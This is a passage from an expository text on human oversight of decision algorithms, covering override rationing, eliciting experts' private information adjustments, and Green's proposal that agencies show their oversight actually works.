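For instance, suppose the rule already makes the best choice half the time, so overriding it gains 0. Overriding gains 2 a quarter of the time and 10 another quarter of the time. Saving the override for the second period therefore gains 3 on average, so in the first period the caseworker should use it for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. This policy gains 4.75 on average, compared with 4.5 for using the override the first time it gains anything.

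If all the gains were a thousand times larger, the threshold would be too, and the caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. How often the caseworker overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their size. If a few cases offer very large gains, it is better to wait for them, but if most gains are similar, it is better to use overrides early.

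The model assumes that caseworkers know exactly how much each override would help, so they never make a bad one. A limit on overrides therefore never improves decisions in this model. A caseworker with two overrides would gain 6 on average.

Rationing overrides could help people who do make mistakes, provided they know which of their overrides are most likely to be right. In the first section's example, a person overrode 20 cases in 100 and was right in 12 of them, which raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. If 8 of the correct overrides were among the 10 the person felt surest about, a limit of 10 would raise accuracy to 91%. If the person's confidence did not predict which overrides were correct, and 6 of the 10 were right, the limit would lower accuracy to 87%. The baseball players in the section on appeals also had a limited number of challenges, and some let important errors stand.

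Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer. The researchers used decision trees to infer a standing rule from the records and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a service when people had recently left it and freed up places. They overrode the rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year.

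These findings are descriptive, and neither shows whether the households did better. The first fits the idea that caseworkers override more when an override uses less of a scarce resource. The second is what the model predicts if most gains are similar, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could also explain it. Because the researchers inferred the rule, some apparent overrides may only reflect mistakes in that inference.

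### Giving the algorithm what the person knows

People who override an AI have to judge how much their own information should count, and they often judge badly. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose leaving that judgment to the algorithm. They recommend asking people how far a forecast should move because of what only they know, and giving the algorithm this "private information adjustment" as an input. In their study of predicting how long operations will take, summarised by Chen, Hu and Li (2022) in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, they find that asking for the adjustment works better than asking for a complete forecast. They also find that people can improve an algorithm's predictions even when their own are less accurate.

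Asking a person only for an adjustment to the algorithm's estimate keeps their misreading of data the algorithm already has out of the final estimate. For example, if a hospital's records suggest that an operation will take 120 minutes, the surgeon might add 30 for scar tissue that the records don't mention.

The algorithm can then learn from past operations how much weight to give such adjustments. If operations have run an average of only 20 minutes over its forecast when surgeons added 30, it will add 20 and predict 140 minutes. In the remedy for naïve advice weighting, people were also asked to separate out what only they knew, but they still had to choose the final figure themselves. Here the algorithm calculates the weight from past operations, so surgeons don't have to know how accurate they are or how accurate the algorithm is.

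This works only if the organisation sees what happens afterwards. A hospital learns how long every operation took, but a lender never learns whether a borrower it refused would have repaid, so it can't easily check the adjustments that led to refusals. Past cases are also little help with a fact that has never come up before.

People may also start to exaggerate. A surgeon who notices that the algorithm cuts every adjustment by a third could ask for 45 minutes to get 30. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky leave designs of this kind out of their experiment partly because people might report strategically. They calculated that the best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's predictions would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% they measured for selective automation. But this calculation used people's overall judgements, made after they had seen the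 AI's prediction, so it does not test the value of asking people only for information that only they have.

An algorithm that makes the final decision can produce an absurd result, for instance because someone typed 300 minutes instead of 30, so an organisation that adopts this design may want to keep a veto for obvious failures.

### Should institutions have to show that oversight works?

Laws often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person checking the results,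 and that they let the agency and the company that sold the algorithm blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would explain why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights or can't be trusted would not pass, regardless of the planned oversight.

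The two kinds of evidence require the two comparisons from the first section. People using the algorithm have to do better than people without it and better than the algorithm alone. An agency with results like those in Green and Yiling Chen's 2019 experiment would pass the first test but fail the second.

One reply to Green is that oversight has benefits besides accuracy. Yang and colleagues found, for example, that the savings bank's customers were more willing to follow advice when bankers were involved. However, this finding partly supports Green, because the bankers increased customers' trust without measurably improving the advice.

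A harder objection for Green is that people may be most useful when something unexpected goes wrong, which a trial beforehand is unlikely to capture. Chen, Hu and Li model a simple override in which a person limits an algorithm's decisions. In their example, an algorithm recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager caps it at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. They show that such limits usually add nothing when an algorithm keeps improving with more data, but can help when it lacks important facts, rests on a wrong model or receives corrupted data. An agency may not know in advance that it will have any of these problems.

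Allegheny County's screening tool read missing records as zeros, and call workers caught some of the resulting errors. If overrides lower a tool's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in a normal week but raise it by 40 points in the one week in a hundred when the tool is broken, they raise accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. A trial run only in normal weeks would show only the harm, and an agency that relied on it would remove a useful safeguard.

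Agencies could answer this objection by planting faults in a trial, as Schlicker and colleagues did with their heart-sound AI. Results like theirs would be evidence that staff could catch some failures, but also that the agency needed another way to detect failures.
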